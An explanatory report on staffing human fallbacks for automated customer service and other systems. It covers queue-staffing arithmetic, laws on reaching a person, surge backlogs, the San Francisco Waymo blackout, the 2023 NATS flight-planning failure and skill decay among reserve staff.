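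The condition that anyone can take any case matters a lot for residual cases, which often need a specialist. If the six requests an hour handled by the table's team of five were split equally between two subjects, such as tax and benefits, with separate staff for each, each subject would need four people. The company would then need eight people instead of five. Training staff to handle both subjects would save three posts, if the subjects are close enough for one person to know both well.

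When callers hang up, the formula overestimates the wait for those who stay, because each departure shortens the queue. Hang-ups may be common. In a company survey of 594 consumers, quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), 81% said they would rather wait a minute or more for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately, but only 16% of that group said they would wait 11 minutes or more. People don't always do what they tell a survey, but a deployer with long queues should expect many callers to leave before anyone answers. If it leaves those callers out of its waiting-time figures, the service will look better than it is.

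Most offices do not receive requests at the steady rate the formula assumes, because Monday morning is busier than Thursday afternoon. If requests to the team of five rose from six to 12 an hour and stayed there, staff would answer only about 52% of them within three minutes. The company would need eight people for those hours. A deployer has to run the calculation for each part of the day and week and build the shifts from the results. If one fault sends hundreds of people to staff at the same moment, the requests are no longer independent and the formula does not apply.

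### From posts to employees

Keeping five people on duty takes more than five employees. Suppose an office opens ten hours a day, five days a week. Filling five posts for those 50 hours takes 250 hours of work. If each employee is paid for 40 hours a week, and leave, sickness, breaks, meetings and training take up 30% of that, each has 28 hours left for cases. The office then needs nine employees. A service that answers round the clock is open 168 hours a week, so at 28 hours per employee, each post takes six employees.

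Practice takes staff time too. If the office gives each employee four more hours a week for training, 24 hours remain for cases and the office needs 11 employees instead of nine. If a deployer plans training but leaves it out of this calculation, staff will cancel the training whenever the phones are busy.

In the team of five, each person is busy with requests only 40% of the time on average. A small team needs this idle time to keep waits short, even though it looks like waste on a monthly report. The company can recover some of it by giving staff work that they can put down when a call comes in, such as written appeals. The team's idle time adds up to 150 hours a week, which is more than the 120 hours of appeals in the earlier example. But interruptions would take up a good part of that time, and a reviewer who keeps losing their place in a file may decide it badly.

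Staffing for appeals requires a different calculation from staffing for calls. Appeals can wait a few days, so the deployer needs little spare capacity, but even a small permanent shortage eventually causes long delays. Suppose appeals take 120 hours of work a week. Five employees working 28 hours each can handle that comfortably, but four can do only 112 hours. The backlog then grows by fewer than three cases a week, which hardly anyone would notice. After a year it reaches about 140 cases, and a new appeal waits nearly four weeks before someone opens it.

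### Laws that set response times

US federal guidance sets no staffing level for fallbacks. Some recent consumer laws come closer to setting one, because a company that must answer within a few minutes has to employ people who can do so.

| | Spain, Law 10/2025 | California, AB 1609 | New York City, proposed rule | EU, Directive 2023/2673 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must comply | Basic services of any size, and other large companies | Businesses with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Businesses that use automated customer service in the city | Firms that sell financial services at a distance |
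| Route to a person | Option in the main menu and at any point in a chatbot conversation | Common command, prompt or menu choice | Single step | On request, where the firm uses online tools |
| Time to reach a person | Under three minutes for 95% of requests, on average | Good-faith effort at 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | No fixed number of minutes | No fixed number of minutes |
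| Status | Companies must comply by 28 December 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Proposed | Applies since 19 June 2026 |

Spain's standard, used in the worked example, is the strictest. Its law, *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (2025), bans automatic answering as the only form of customer service. A customer who contacts a company by phone or electronically can ask for a person from the start, and that person must reply in real time. A dissatisfied customer can then ask for a supervisor. If the transfer takes three minutes or more, the company may instead call back on the same working day. Companies may not cut customers off because of a long wait, and they must give older and disabled callers priority.

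The Spanish law also requires companies to have adequate human and technical resources for the job, which they may adjust to seasonal needs. The people who answer customers must have suitable training, and so must the people who design and manage the automated tools. The second requirement is unusual and sensible, since the designers decide which cases reach the staff. Suppliers of electricity and other continuous basic services must take reports of interruptions at any hour, so under the assumptions above each post on that line requires six employees.

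The phrase "on average" weakens the three-minute rule because the article doesn't specify the period to average over. Companies evaluate their service yearly, with an outside audit, so the period may well be a year. Suppose 95% of calls come in ordinary hours and staff answer 99% of those in time. The company would then meet the standard even if four out of five callers in the busiest hours waited too long.

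The full rule does not apply to financial and telecommunications companies, which follow their own sector's rules first. A telecoms operator only has to guarantee a person as a last resort. The law's binding provision gives companies twelve months to adapt, although its preamble mentions six. *How does the Customer Services Act 10/2025 of 26 December affect insurers?* (García Caballero and Muelas García, 2026) also puts the end of this period at 28 December 2026.

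California's law started out nearly as strict. Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026) introduced the bill in January with a limit of five minutes. On 28 September the governor signed a softer version, which GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces in full. During regular business hours, a large business must make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer to an agent within 15 minutes or to offer a specific appointment within one business day. Once an agent has answered, the business must also try to limit each further wait to 15 minutes and all the waits together to an hour.

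The longer limit saves only a few staff. To answer 95% of requests within 15 minutes, the team of 15 could shrink to 12, and the team of five to four. Appointments save more, because a company that books every request into a slot on the next working day doesn't need spare people for when several customers call at once. Six requests an hour at 20 minutes each keep two people busy, so three would probably be enough. However, the customer has to be free at the appointed time. The business appears to be free to choose either option, since attempting either one is enough to comply.

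The law defines "good faith" generously. A business meets the definition if it has commercially reasonable and practicable standards designed to achieve compliance, even if some customers wait longer. The law also excuses a business that can't comply because of an information technology outage, which is when customers may need a person most. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one. But National Law Review's *California's New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access* warns that consumers may use a violation to sue under the state's unfair competition law.

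New York City proposed its rule on 20 October 2026. Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida” en la atención* (2026) explains that customers could reach a person with one button, voice command or menu choice, without giving a reason. Fines would run from $525 to $3,500. If no representative is free or the wait is unreasonably long, the business could instead explain another way to get help, such as an email address, a form or a voicemail box with a promised reply time. A business could therefore meet the duty to provide a route to a person without having anyone available at that moment. It would still have a more general duty to help customers in a "reasonable and timely manner", according to *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026).

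The rule was still a proposal in late November, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems* gives 19 November as the date of the public hearing, but Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) gives 18 December for both the hearing and the comment deadline.

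The EU directive is narrower, covering financial contracts that consumers make at a distance, such as a loan or an insurance policy taken out online. If the firm uses online tools to explain the contract, the consumer has a right to human intervention before signing and, in justified cases, afterwards. The directive doesn't limit how long the consumer may have to wait for it.

Under rules Colorado adopted in November 2026, by contrast, consumers may ask for human review of an adverse automated decision "to the extent commercially reasonable", according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*. What is reasonable depends partly on the cost of review and the availability of qualified staff. This is a little circular, since a company that has let its reviewers go can give the shortage as a reason to refuse review. But it would have to support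 the refusal with specific evidence, and a regulator could ask why it has so few reviewers. The underlying law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a federal court order restricts its enforcement for now.

### The dispute over time limits

Businesses objected most strongly to the bill's time limits. CalChamber (2026), California's chamber of commerce, led a coalition that asked for changes to the bill's "arbitrary time clocks". The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called the five-minute version too rigid. The problem is real because demand fluctuates, and a company that must meet a limit in its busiest hour has to pay people who have little to do in other hours. In the earlier example, doubling the requests raises the number of people needed from five to eight.

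The final California law largely addresses this point. Businesses can offer appointments to move work from busy hours to quiet ones, and a business with reasonable plans doesn't break the law if those plans fail on an unusual day. Spain's use of an average has a similar effect. If anything, these concessions go too far, because a fallback can comply even if it is slow when many people need it.

InternetWorks, a group of internet companies that opposed the time limits, also told the Senate committee that they would push agents to put speed ahead of solving the problem. A simple calculation supports this concern. If the team of five cuts its calls from 20 minutes to 15, four people can answer more than 95% of requests within three minutes, so the company needs one fewer person. But if one in five of the shortened calls leaves the problem unsolved and leads to another call, requests rise from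 six an hour to 7.5, and the four people answer only about 90% in time. A company that measured only waiting times would see slightly longer waits and might conclude that its calls were still too long.

This is a reason not to judge staff by speed. It is a weaker reason not to limit how long callers wait, because a company can also meet the limit by hiring the fifth person. Even without a legal limit, a company has a reason to shorten calls, since shorter calls save wages.

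Another objection was that one rule can't suit very different services. InternetWorks complained that a free app, a paid subscription, a business tool and an online marketplace would all face the same requirements, and that secure online tools are sometimes safer than a phone call. Some of this didn't apply to the June version that the committee was considering, which already left out services with a free option and didn't force companies without phone support to introduce it. That version also exempted some business-to-business lines, but not those that a business used as a customer. The signed version keeps these exceptions and exempts every line meant solely for communication between businesses. But the objection still applies to the fifteen-minute limit, which is long for someone whose flight leaves in an hour and stricter than necessary for a routine product question. A rule that followed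 the White House's principle of more capacity for higher stakes would set different limits for different harms. Spain does this to a small extent by requiring basic service companies to answer questions about an interruption within two hours, while allowing up to 15 working days for most other complaints.

Supporters of the California bill replied mainly by describing what happens without a limit. A coalition of labour unions told the committee that customers spend hours on hold, lose time from work and are sometimes cut off before anything is resolved. It added that failing to reach a pharmacist could affect someone's health. The unions have an interest in the law, which protects call-centre jobs and was sponsored by one of them. In its own analysis, the committee argued more modestly that companies can keep their chatbots as long as customers who ask for a person can reach one. In New York,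 Samuel Levine, the city's consumer protection commissioner, told reporters that companies had used technology to ignore complaints and obstruct refunds, and that he expected AI to make this worse. If he is right about the motive, companies won't fix their queues voluntarily, because the queues save them money.

Neither side offered good evidence on how a time limit affects the quality of help. A fair test would compare how many problems companies solve at the first contact before and after the California law takes effect. Similar companies below the $500 million threshold could serve as a control group.

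### After somebody answers

A limit on how long customers wait for a person doesn't ensure that the person can solve their problem. According to the National Law Review, Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, questioned whether representatives under the New York proposal will solve anything if they have to follow a script or lack authority. Chatbots Behaving Badly points out that the records the city wants businesses to keep would distinguish customers who reached a person from those who entered a queue or received an alternative, but wouldn't show whether anybody then corrected a wrong charge.

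According to Infobae, Steven Fulop, who heads the business group Partnership for New York City, objected to the rule by asking how anyone can tell whether a chatbot has really solved a problem. The question is fair and applies equally to human agents. A deployer can get a rough answer by checking whether the same customer comes back about the same matter, and a better one by following a sample of cases until the refund arrives or the account works again.

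Waiting times also leave out everyone who never joined the queue, such as people who couldn't find the button. Under California's law, they also leave out requests by email, web form or voicemail, which have no 15-minute limit, so a company could improve its figures by steering people towards a form.

Spain also regulates how companies handle complaints. A company has to resolve most complaints within 15 working days and respond to those about billing within five days. It must address each point the customer raised, give full reasons if it refuses, and avoid generic replies. It can't close a complaint just because its own deadline has passed. These rules make it harder for a company to reply quickly without dealing with the complaint, but they don't ensure that the decision is right. An agent who has no power to cancel a wrong charge can still send a prompt, fully reasoned refusal.

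## Staffing for the day the automation fails for everyone

A company whose chatbot handles 600 conversations an hour and passes a tenth of them to people can meet Spain's three-minute standard with 15 staff. If the chatbot fails, all 600 conversations go to those 15 people. At ten minutes each, that is enough work to keep 100 people busy. The Erlang C formula can't account for this surge because it assumes that requests arrive independently, and the extra requests all have the same cause.

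A surge is a sudden rise in the cases people must handle because the automation fails, or refers decisions to them, in many places at once. The most obvious cause is an outage. A faulty update can also cause a surge, as can an unusual event that leaves the software running but pushes its confidence in thousands of decisions below the threshold at the same time.

### How two hours of outage become 34 hours of queue

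Fifteen staff who spend ten minutes on each case can handle 90 an hour. In a two-hour outage, 1,200 cases arrive and staff deal with 180, so 1,020 are waiting when the chatbot comes back. The usual 60 cases an hour still need a person, which leaves staff able to handle 30 an hour from the backlog. Clearing it takes 34 hours, or about three and a half ten-hour working days.

The general formula is:

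$$R = D\cdot\frac{a-s}{s-b}$$

The time needed to clear the backlog is R = D(a − s)/(s − b), where D is the length of the outage. Per hour, a is the total number of cases that arrive, s is the number that staff can handle, and b is the number that need a person on a normal day. Here the fraction is 510/30, or 17, so every minute of outage takes 17 minutes to clear. R is very sensitive to s. After a two-hour outage, the backlog takes 34 hours to clear, compared with 28 hours if one more person is on duty and 58 if two people are off sick.

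These figures are optimistic because they leave out pauses in staff's work, any extra time a case takes without the software, and repeat calls. If 30 people an hour get tired of waiting and call again, and each repeat call takes ten minutes, those calls use up the spare capacity and the queue never shrinks.

The backlog also delays people whose cases had nothing to do with the outage. If staff take cases in order of arrival, someone who needs help from staff just after the chatbot is working again has 1,020 cases ahead of them and waits more than 11 hours.

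### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune. Traffic lights went dark. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, had about 1,000 cars in the city.

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as a human driver should. Sometimes it first sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it can cross, then waits for the answer, which usually comes promptly. The assistant gives advice but doesn't steer the car.

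According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless passenger services, some traffic lights failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above normal and the answers slowed down. Cars waiting for answers sat at dark intersections and added to the traffic jams. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and hurried to park its cars or call them back. It resumed service the next day.

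Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blackout area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it. This is consistent with the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's count of at least 63 retrievals. The Authority also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that seems to be the number of stops, not cars. Some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as a congested merge.

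Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the days after the blackout, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. That is a good record on average, but the failures came close together, at the hour when the streets were already jammed.

At least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency services. According to the Transportation Authority, they delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The phone line that Waymo keeps for such situations was also overloaded. The city's emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent long periods on hold, as Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of their department, recalled in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The mayor eventually telephoned Waymo's chief executive and asked him to get the cars off the road,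 according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Several experts first suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connection. Waymo instead blames a backlog of requests. Nearly all the cars later drove on, which fits Waymo's explanation better but doesn't rule out patches of bad reception.

### How many people were there to answer

In January 2026 a Waymo representative told the Commission that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At a city hearing on 2 March the company apologised but declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote operators it had relative to its fleet, or when it would be able to respond faster.

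Waymo had already reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. Some of the 70 work in the Philippines, and only a specialised team in the United States can move a stopped car, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Fewer than 70 people could therefore have moved stopped cars out of an intersection.

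Whether one agent for 43 cars is enough depends on how often the cars need help. Senator Edward Markey asked Waymo and six other companies about remote assistance, and none of them disclosed how often their staff step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Without that number, outsiders can't work out whether the staffing is adequate.

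If, hypothetically, 700 cars at dark traffic lights request help at once and each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 agents have ten requests each and the last car waits five minutes. It may request help again at another dark light a few streets later.

Answering requests in the wrong order can also make the queue longer. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noted that some stranded robotaxis were blocking others. An agent who answers requests in order of arrival may clear a car to proceed when it still can't move, because the car in front is waiting for its own answer. Smith suggested that poor sorting of requests could cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone. He presented this as speculation, but Waymo later introduced a form of triage, which gives it some support.

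### A check designed for a small fleet

Waymo said it had set up the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment and was now adapting them to its current scale. Such checks need few staff when a company has a few dozen cars, because even a blackout produces only a few dozen questions. The number of questions grows with the fleet, but nobody has a reason to notice this on an ordinary day.

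The company has since installed an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. It told the city that it had given its hotline dispatchers more training and now sorts operational problems by priority.

Marking the area reduces the demand for human help without adding staff. Like lowering a confidence threshold, it lets more cars cross dark intersections without a human check on the days when traffic is least predictable. This may well be the right choice, since the 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars usually manage. Figures on near misses with and without a check would make the case much stronger.

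### The day UK flight plans went back to manual entry

In San Francisco the software kept running but sent too many requests for help. NATS, the company that runs UK air traffic control, lost its flight-planning software altogether on 28 August 2023, a public holiday and one of the busiest days of the year for passengers. The details come from the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which an outside panel wrote for the Civil Aviation Authority, the UK's aviation regulator.

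At 8:32 am the software received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The plan included a point coded DVL, for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. Deauville in France has the same code, and the software mixed up the two. It calculated that the plane would leave UK airspace before entering it, and shut down to keep bad data from reaching the controllers. The backup system ran the same software, received the same plan and also shut down, about 20 seconds after the plan first arrived.

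At busy times the software processes 700 to 800 flight plans an hour, while staff could enter only about 60 by hand. NATS had designed the manual process to correct the few plans that the software rejected, and had seven terminals and enough trained people for that job. Its other control centre also had terminals, but nobody there had learned to enter a full plan.

NATS had some time to respond, because the controllers' system always holds flight data for the next four hours. But routes and times keep changing, and NATS estimates that staff can keep up with the changes by hand for only about two hours. So it set limits for UK airspace of 360 flights an hour from 11:00, 60 from about 12:30, and 30 from 13:00. The panel knew of no safety incident that resulted directly from the failure.

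The repair took almost six hours. The engineers on site couldn't fix the fault, and nobody could do a full restart remotely. The colleague who knew the system better was on call at home because of the holiday and needed an hour and a half to get there to do it. NATS contacted its design specialist only as that restart began, more than three hours into the failure. The restart didn't help, because the same flight plan was still at the front of the queue and stopped the software each time. After four hours NATS brought in the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, whose engineers found the solution within 30 minutes by the company's own estimate.

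The order of the calls probably caused more delay than the hour and a half on the road. The software was running again 1 hour and 48 minutes after the first conference call with the manufacturer. If NATS had made that call at 9:30 and the work had gone at the same pace, the software would have been running again at about 11:18, shortly after the first restrictions began. This estimate is a little optimistic, because NATS's engineers had ruled out several causes by the time they called, and the manufacturer said that this helped, but calling earlier would have taken very little effort.

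The NATS failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, and another 95,000 arrived more than three hours late. International Airport Review's *UK Civil Aviation Authority to launch independent review of NATS technical failure* (2023) quotes Mark Harper, then Transport Secretary, as referring to more than 1,500 flights. At about 200 passengers a flight, that is consistent with the number of passengers whose flights were cancelled. Some travellers didn't get home until the following weekend.

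### What enough people would have cost

The panel asked NATS what a stronger human fallback would cost. NATS replied that about 200 extra staff, working around the clock in the seven busiest months, could process 80% as many plans as the software, at a cost of £10.75 million a year. To keep a system expert on site at all times in both centres, NATS would need 102 more engineers, at £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year.

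The panel put the total cost of the failure at £75 million to £100 million. The 200 extra staff would therefore pay for themselves only if they prevented all the damage from a failure of this size at least once every seven to nine years. NATS also expected so much manual entry to cause more errors and an unacceptable safety risk. The panel agreed that the expense was not justified, though the estimates came from NATS, which would have had to hire the staff. It did recommend that NATS match its engineers' hours to the level of traffic, and thought there was a case for having an expert on site throughout the busy summer season.

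NATS paid a penalty of about £1.8 million for its delays that year, while the failure cost airlines about £65 million. Even a much cheaper reserve would look like a waste of money if NATS counted only its own costs.

The easiest protection would have been a software check a few lines long. In tests in June 2024, NATS found that the 2018 version of its software would have set the problem plan aside for a person and carried on with the others. The manufacturer had rewritten the software in 2021 and the new version lacked that check, which NATS hadn't known existed. With the check, the Paris flight would have given staff one extra plan to process by hand, rather than the 800 an hour they faced.

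### Where the recommendations stand

The panel made 34 recommendations. The Civil Aviation Authority considered 32 of them complete or "embedded" in normal practice by the end of 2025, according to its *Recommendations from the Independent Review* (2025). It closed the other two in its *Addendum* of June 2026. One of these was the review of contingency arrangements, which had led NATS to create the post of Traffic Volume Manager.

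The label "embedded" can mean very little. It was applied to new enforcement powers for the regulator, which the government had only promised to pursue. On engineers' hours, the regulator accepted a revised command structure for incidents and changes to job roles, and its entry mentions no extra engineers on site. The entries on contingency arrangements don't give a new figure for how many flight plans staff can enter by hand, which would show whether the next failure would be less severe.

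The regulator also credits NATS's response to another incident, on 30 July 2025, with preventing disruption on the scale of 2023. This is encouraging, although the regulator itself approved the changes.

### When the supplier withdraws the model

Many deployers rent an AI model from another company and reach it over the internet. If the supplier withdraws the model, which it can do for safety, legal or commercial reasons, all of its deployers lose it at the same time. Unlike an outage, a withdrawal may be permanent.

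In the office with 15 staff, the queue would grow by 510 cases every hour without a model. After one ten-hour day it would hold 5,100 cases, and staff would need 17 working days to clear the backlog once a replacement was running.

A replacement model can also send staff more cases than they can handle. Suppose the new model is almost as good, but passes 20% of cases to people instead of 10%. Staff now receive 120 cases an hour and can handle 90, so the queue grows by 300 a day even after the company has declared the problem solved. A deployer should therefore test a substitute on its own past cases in advance and count how many reach staff. It also has to reset the confidence threshold, because a score of 80% from one model may not mean the same as 80% from another.

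A second supplier that handles a small share of cases all the time is a better safeguard than one that is only named in a contingency plan. The deployer pays for two connections and two sets of tests, but learns about problems early. The two services also have to be separate. If they run on the same underlying model, both can become unavailable at once, much as NATS's backup system failed on the same flight plan as the main one.

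A contract can require the supplier to give notice before withdrawing a model. This helps when the withdrawal is planned, but a court order or a sudden safety problem may leave no time for notice. When a widely used model disappears, its former users will all be looking for the same temporary staff and alternative models in the same week.

Even a deployer that owns its system can lack knowledge it depends on. NATS's experts knew each of the two connected systems well, but they needed the manufacturer's engineers to work out how the connection between them had caused the failure. The panel also heard that the staff who can maintain the present software will have retired by 2030, when its much-delayed replacement is due.

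### Comparing the remedies

The table shows several remedies for the two-hour outage, each applied on its own. All the staff numbers are invented, and each person handles six cases an hour.

| Remedy | Cases waiting when the software returns | Hours to clear | Main cost or limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday staff only | 1,020 | 34 | Long waits for everyone |
| Ten more staff on every shift | 900 | 10 | Ten extra wages every day |
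| 15 on-call staff who start after one hour | 930 | 7.75 | Standby pay; too late for a short outage |
| 15 colleagues from other departments, at once | 840 | 7 | Training; their own work stops for nine hours |
| Half of the people agree to come back later | 420 | 14 | Only for cases that can wait |
| The software takes its usual nine-tenths of the backlog | 1,020 | 3.4 | Only if the cases are still in a form it can process |

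On-call staff hardly reduce the number of people waiting at the end of the outage, but they shorten the recovery by more than a day. Most of this benefit comes after the software is back, so a manager who sends them home at that point loses it. They also need desks, passwords and equipment. NATS had seven terminals, so a hundred volunteers would have been little use.

Colleagues from other departments are easier to train for an outage than it may seem, because most of the extra cases are routine ones that the software normally handles. They can take those cases while the specialists keep the hard ones. They need to practise, or they will have forgotten how to handle the routine cases by the time they are needed.

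Several organisations or regions can share one pool of reserve staff. The office with 15 staff would need 85 more people to keep up with a complete outage. Ten such offices could share one pool of 85, as long as their outages never overlap. If all ten rent the same model and the supplier withdraws it, each gets only eight or nine of the 85 people it needs. Waymo shares its agents across cities in the same way. They can concentrate on a blackout in one city, but after a bad update to the whole fleet, every city would need them at once.

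Triage takes few resources and can prevent the worst harm. If one in 20 cases is urgent, a two-hour outage would bring 60 urgent cases. Staff have time for 180 cases, so they could help with every urgent one during the outage. Without triage, most of the urgent cases would wait in the queue with everybody else. The deployer needs a quick way to recognise them, such as a single question at the start of the call. Staff could then turn to the cases that would have needed a person anyway and leave the routine ones until the software is working again. But triage adds no capacity, so some people whose cases look unimportant will wait longer than they would without it.

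A deployer can also reduce the service on purpose, as NATS did when it limited flights. A benefits agency could keep paying last month's amount to existing claimants and check their files later. It would overpay some people, which is usually less harmful than leaving everyone unpaid. This wouldn't help new applicants, so staff would have to start with them.

### Stopping in time, and in the right place

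Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune that the blackout had exposed an "operational management failure". He thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars began to have problems. Waymo says it waited about 55 minutes after the requests surged.

The company can make that decision faster with a fixed rule than in a meeting. In the office example, the queue passes 50 people about six minutes after the chatbot fails. The company could decide in advance that at 50 it will stop taking non-urgent cases and call in the reserve. A trigger set too low would interrupt the service every busy lunchtime, so the company should first compare the trigger with the queue's ordinary peaks.

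It also matters where the system stops, because a car that waits in the middle of an intersection blocks the road. Smith has argued for years that the industry's technical standard should set a minimum for what counts as a safe state. He would arguably give a car a lower rating for autonomy if it pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't. If cars can pull over by themselves, a surge of requests is less urgent and can wait in a queue.

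Some systems, such as air traffic control, can't stop at all, because planes are already in the air when the automation fails. The deployer then needs enough stored data for staff to keep working while they slow new arrivals, like the four hours of flight data at NATS. Stopping can also harm people. If many people come to depend on robotaxis, a fleet that parks itself during an earthquake leaves them without a way out.

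### Proof of capacity before growth

Growth makes a surge worse even if a company keeps up its everyday standard. Suppose the chatbot's work doubles to 1,200 conversations an hour and it still passes a tenth of them to staff. The company needs 25 staff to answer 95% of those requests within three minutes, according to the Erlang C formula. They can handle 150 cases an hour, but the everyday load takes up 120, so the spare capacity is still 30. A two-hour outage now leaves 2,100 cases, which take 70 hours to clear instead of 34.

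This supports a proposal in *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, a Reuters report in Insurance Journal. Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, said that robotaxi companies should meet additional permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. Koopman wanted proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake, and Cummings wanted the federal government to make sure that backup remote operations exist for catastrophic failures.

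Such a rule would work best if it specified the result and let the deployer choose the method. For example, it could require the deployer to clear the backlog from a two-hour outage within ten hours. The office with 15 staff could comply by employing 25 on every shift or by using one of the cheaper arrangements in the table.

California hasn't gone that far. On 14 August 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's expansion into more of Northern and Southern California (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). In May the Commission's staff had asked Waymo how it protects riders during operational disruptions, and the company described its response teams, its measures to limit operations and its messages to riders. San Diego's transit agency, citing the blackout, had protested that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys. Staff ruled the protest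 out of scope because they could only check whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met the existing requirements. The plan doesn't have to specify a number of remote staff or a time for clearing a surge. The Department of Motor Vehicles handles questions about safe driving, and broader policy belongs to a separate rulemaking, in which Waymo has argued that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the Commission to address.

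The argument against a limit on growth is that limiting growth delays the benefits. Twenty-nine organisations and individuals, including Mothers Against Drunk Driving and the National Federation of the Blind of California, wrote in support of Waymo's expansion. They expected it to reduce collisions and give people who can't drive more independence, and if they are right, each month of delay does harm.

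But the delay could have been short. By 30 January 2026, less than six weeks after the blackout, Waymo reported that it had the new alert and the system for marking blackout areas in place. If the state had asked for a plan for a large blackout before the fleet grew, the company could probably have made the same changes about as quickly. A company that had to recruit and train hundreds of remote agents would need much longer and would have a better reason to complain.

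## Keeping people able to do the work

Reserve staff shorten an outage only if they can still decide cases without the software. They may lose that ability through lack of practice, which is called skill decay. Psychologists have studied skill decay for more than a century, usually by teaching people a task and testing them again after a period without practice.

### What fades and what lasts

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 189 results from 53 articles. People tested straight after training had lost almost nothing. After more than a year without practice, the average score was 1.4 standard deviations lower. If scores follow the usual bell curve, the average person was then doing worse than about 92% of people had done at the end of training.

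How much this decline matters depends on how widely people's scores varied to begin with. Suppose newly trained caseworkers average 90 points out of 100. If the standard deviation is five, they would average 83 a year later, which may be good enough. If it is 15, they would average 69.

Skill at mental tasks faded more than skill at physical ones, and accuracy faded more than speed. Someone who returns to a task after a long break may therefore work at nearly the old pace but make more mistakes, which a manager who watches only handling times won't notice. This isn't true of every task. Arthur and colleagues mention an earlier review of astronauts' motor skills, in which the ability to finish in time declined before accuracy did.

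People also forget fixed procedures easily. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, linked greater decay to longer gaps in practice, heavier mental demands and tasks with a set sequence of steps, such as a pilot's preflight check. Continuous skills like steering last better, perhaps because a person repeats the same movement many times in each attempt. Staff in a benefits office would probably keep their phone manner and typing, but they would be more likely to forget the 12 steps for issuing a payment by hand, or how to work out why a wage record looks odd.

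These averages are a poor guide to any particular office. Laboratory studies supplied 88% of the results that Arthur and colleagues pooled, and an experienced caseworker has done the job far more often than a volunteer who learned a task for an experiment. Continuing to practice a task after learning it, which psychologists call overlearning, is among the best protections against decay. A deployer also can't use the averages to decide whether to retrain staff every three months or every nine. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) criticizes earlier reviews on related grounds, because they relied on a modest number of studies, most of them with short gaps, and didn't treat the length of the gap as a continuous variable.

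### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and removed the automation in steps. With the autopilot off, the pilots steered by hand but still followed instructions from the flight director. With the flight director off too, they had to work out where to steer from their instruments. With all the automation off, they also had to keep track in their heads of where they were and where they should be going.

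*Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that pilots' hand control and instrument scanning held up well, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking, such as following the plane's position without a map display. Stephen Casner, a NASA researcher, told Inside Science that keeping this mental picture up to date is "flat-out intellectual work". His team suggested that how well pilots do this may depend on how actively they supervise the automation. If so, pilots can get some practice while the autopilot flies by continuing to work out the next step rather than merely waiting for an alarm.

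The experiment compared levels of automation and did not follow the same pilots over several years, so some may never have been good at flying without a map. The evidence that hand-flying skills last is also mixed. In a published letter, three researchers from the colonoscopy study discussed below cite Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) as evidence that too much automation had weakened pilots' manual skills.

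Regulators have mostly responded with advice. The US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines in 2013 to promote manual flying when conditions allow, and published fuller guidance on managing the flight path in 2022. The binding requirements are narrower. Since 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots in certain hand-flown manoeuvres, including slow flight and instrument arrivals. A much older rule requires airline pilots to have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. This minimum is clear and easy to check, but pilots can meet it without navigating unaided, and it mostly exercises the physical skill that lasted well in Casner's experiment.

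### The Polish colonoscopy study

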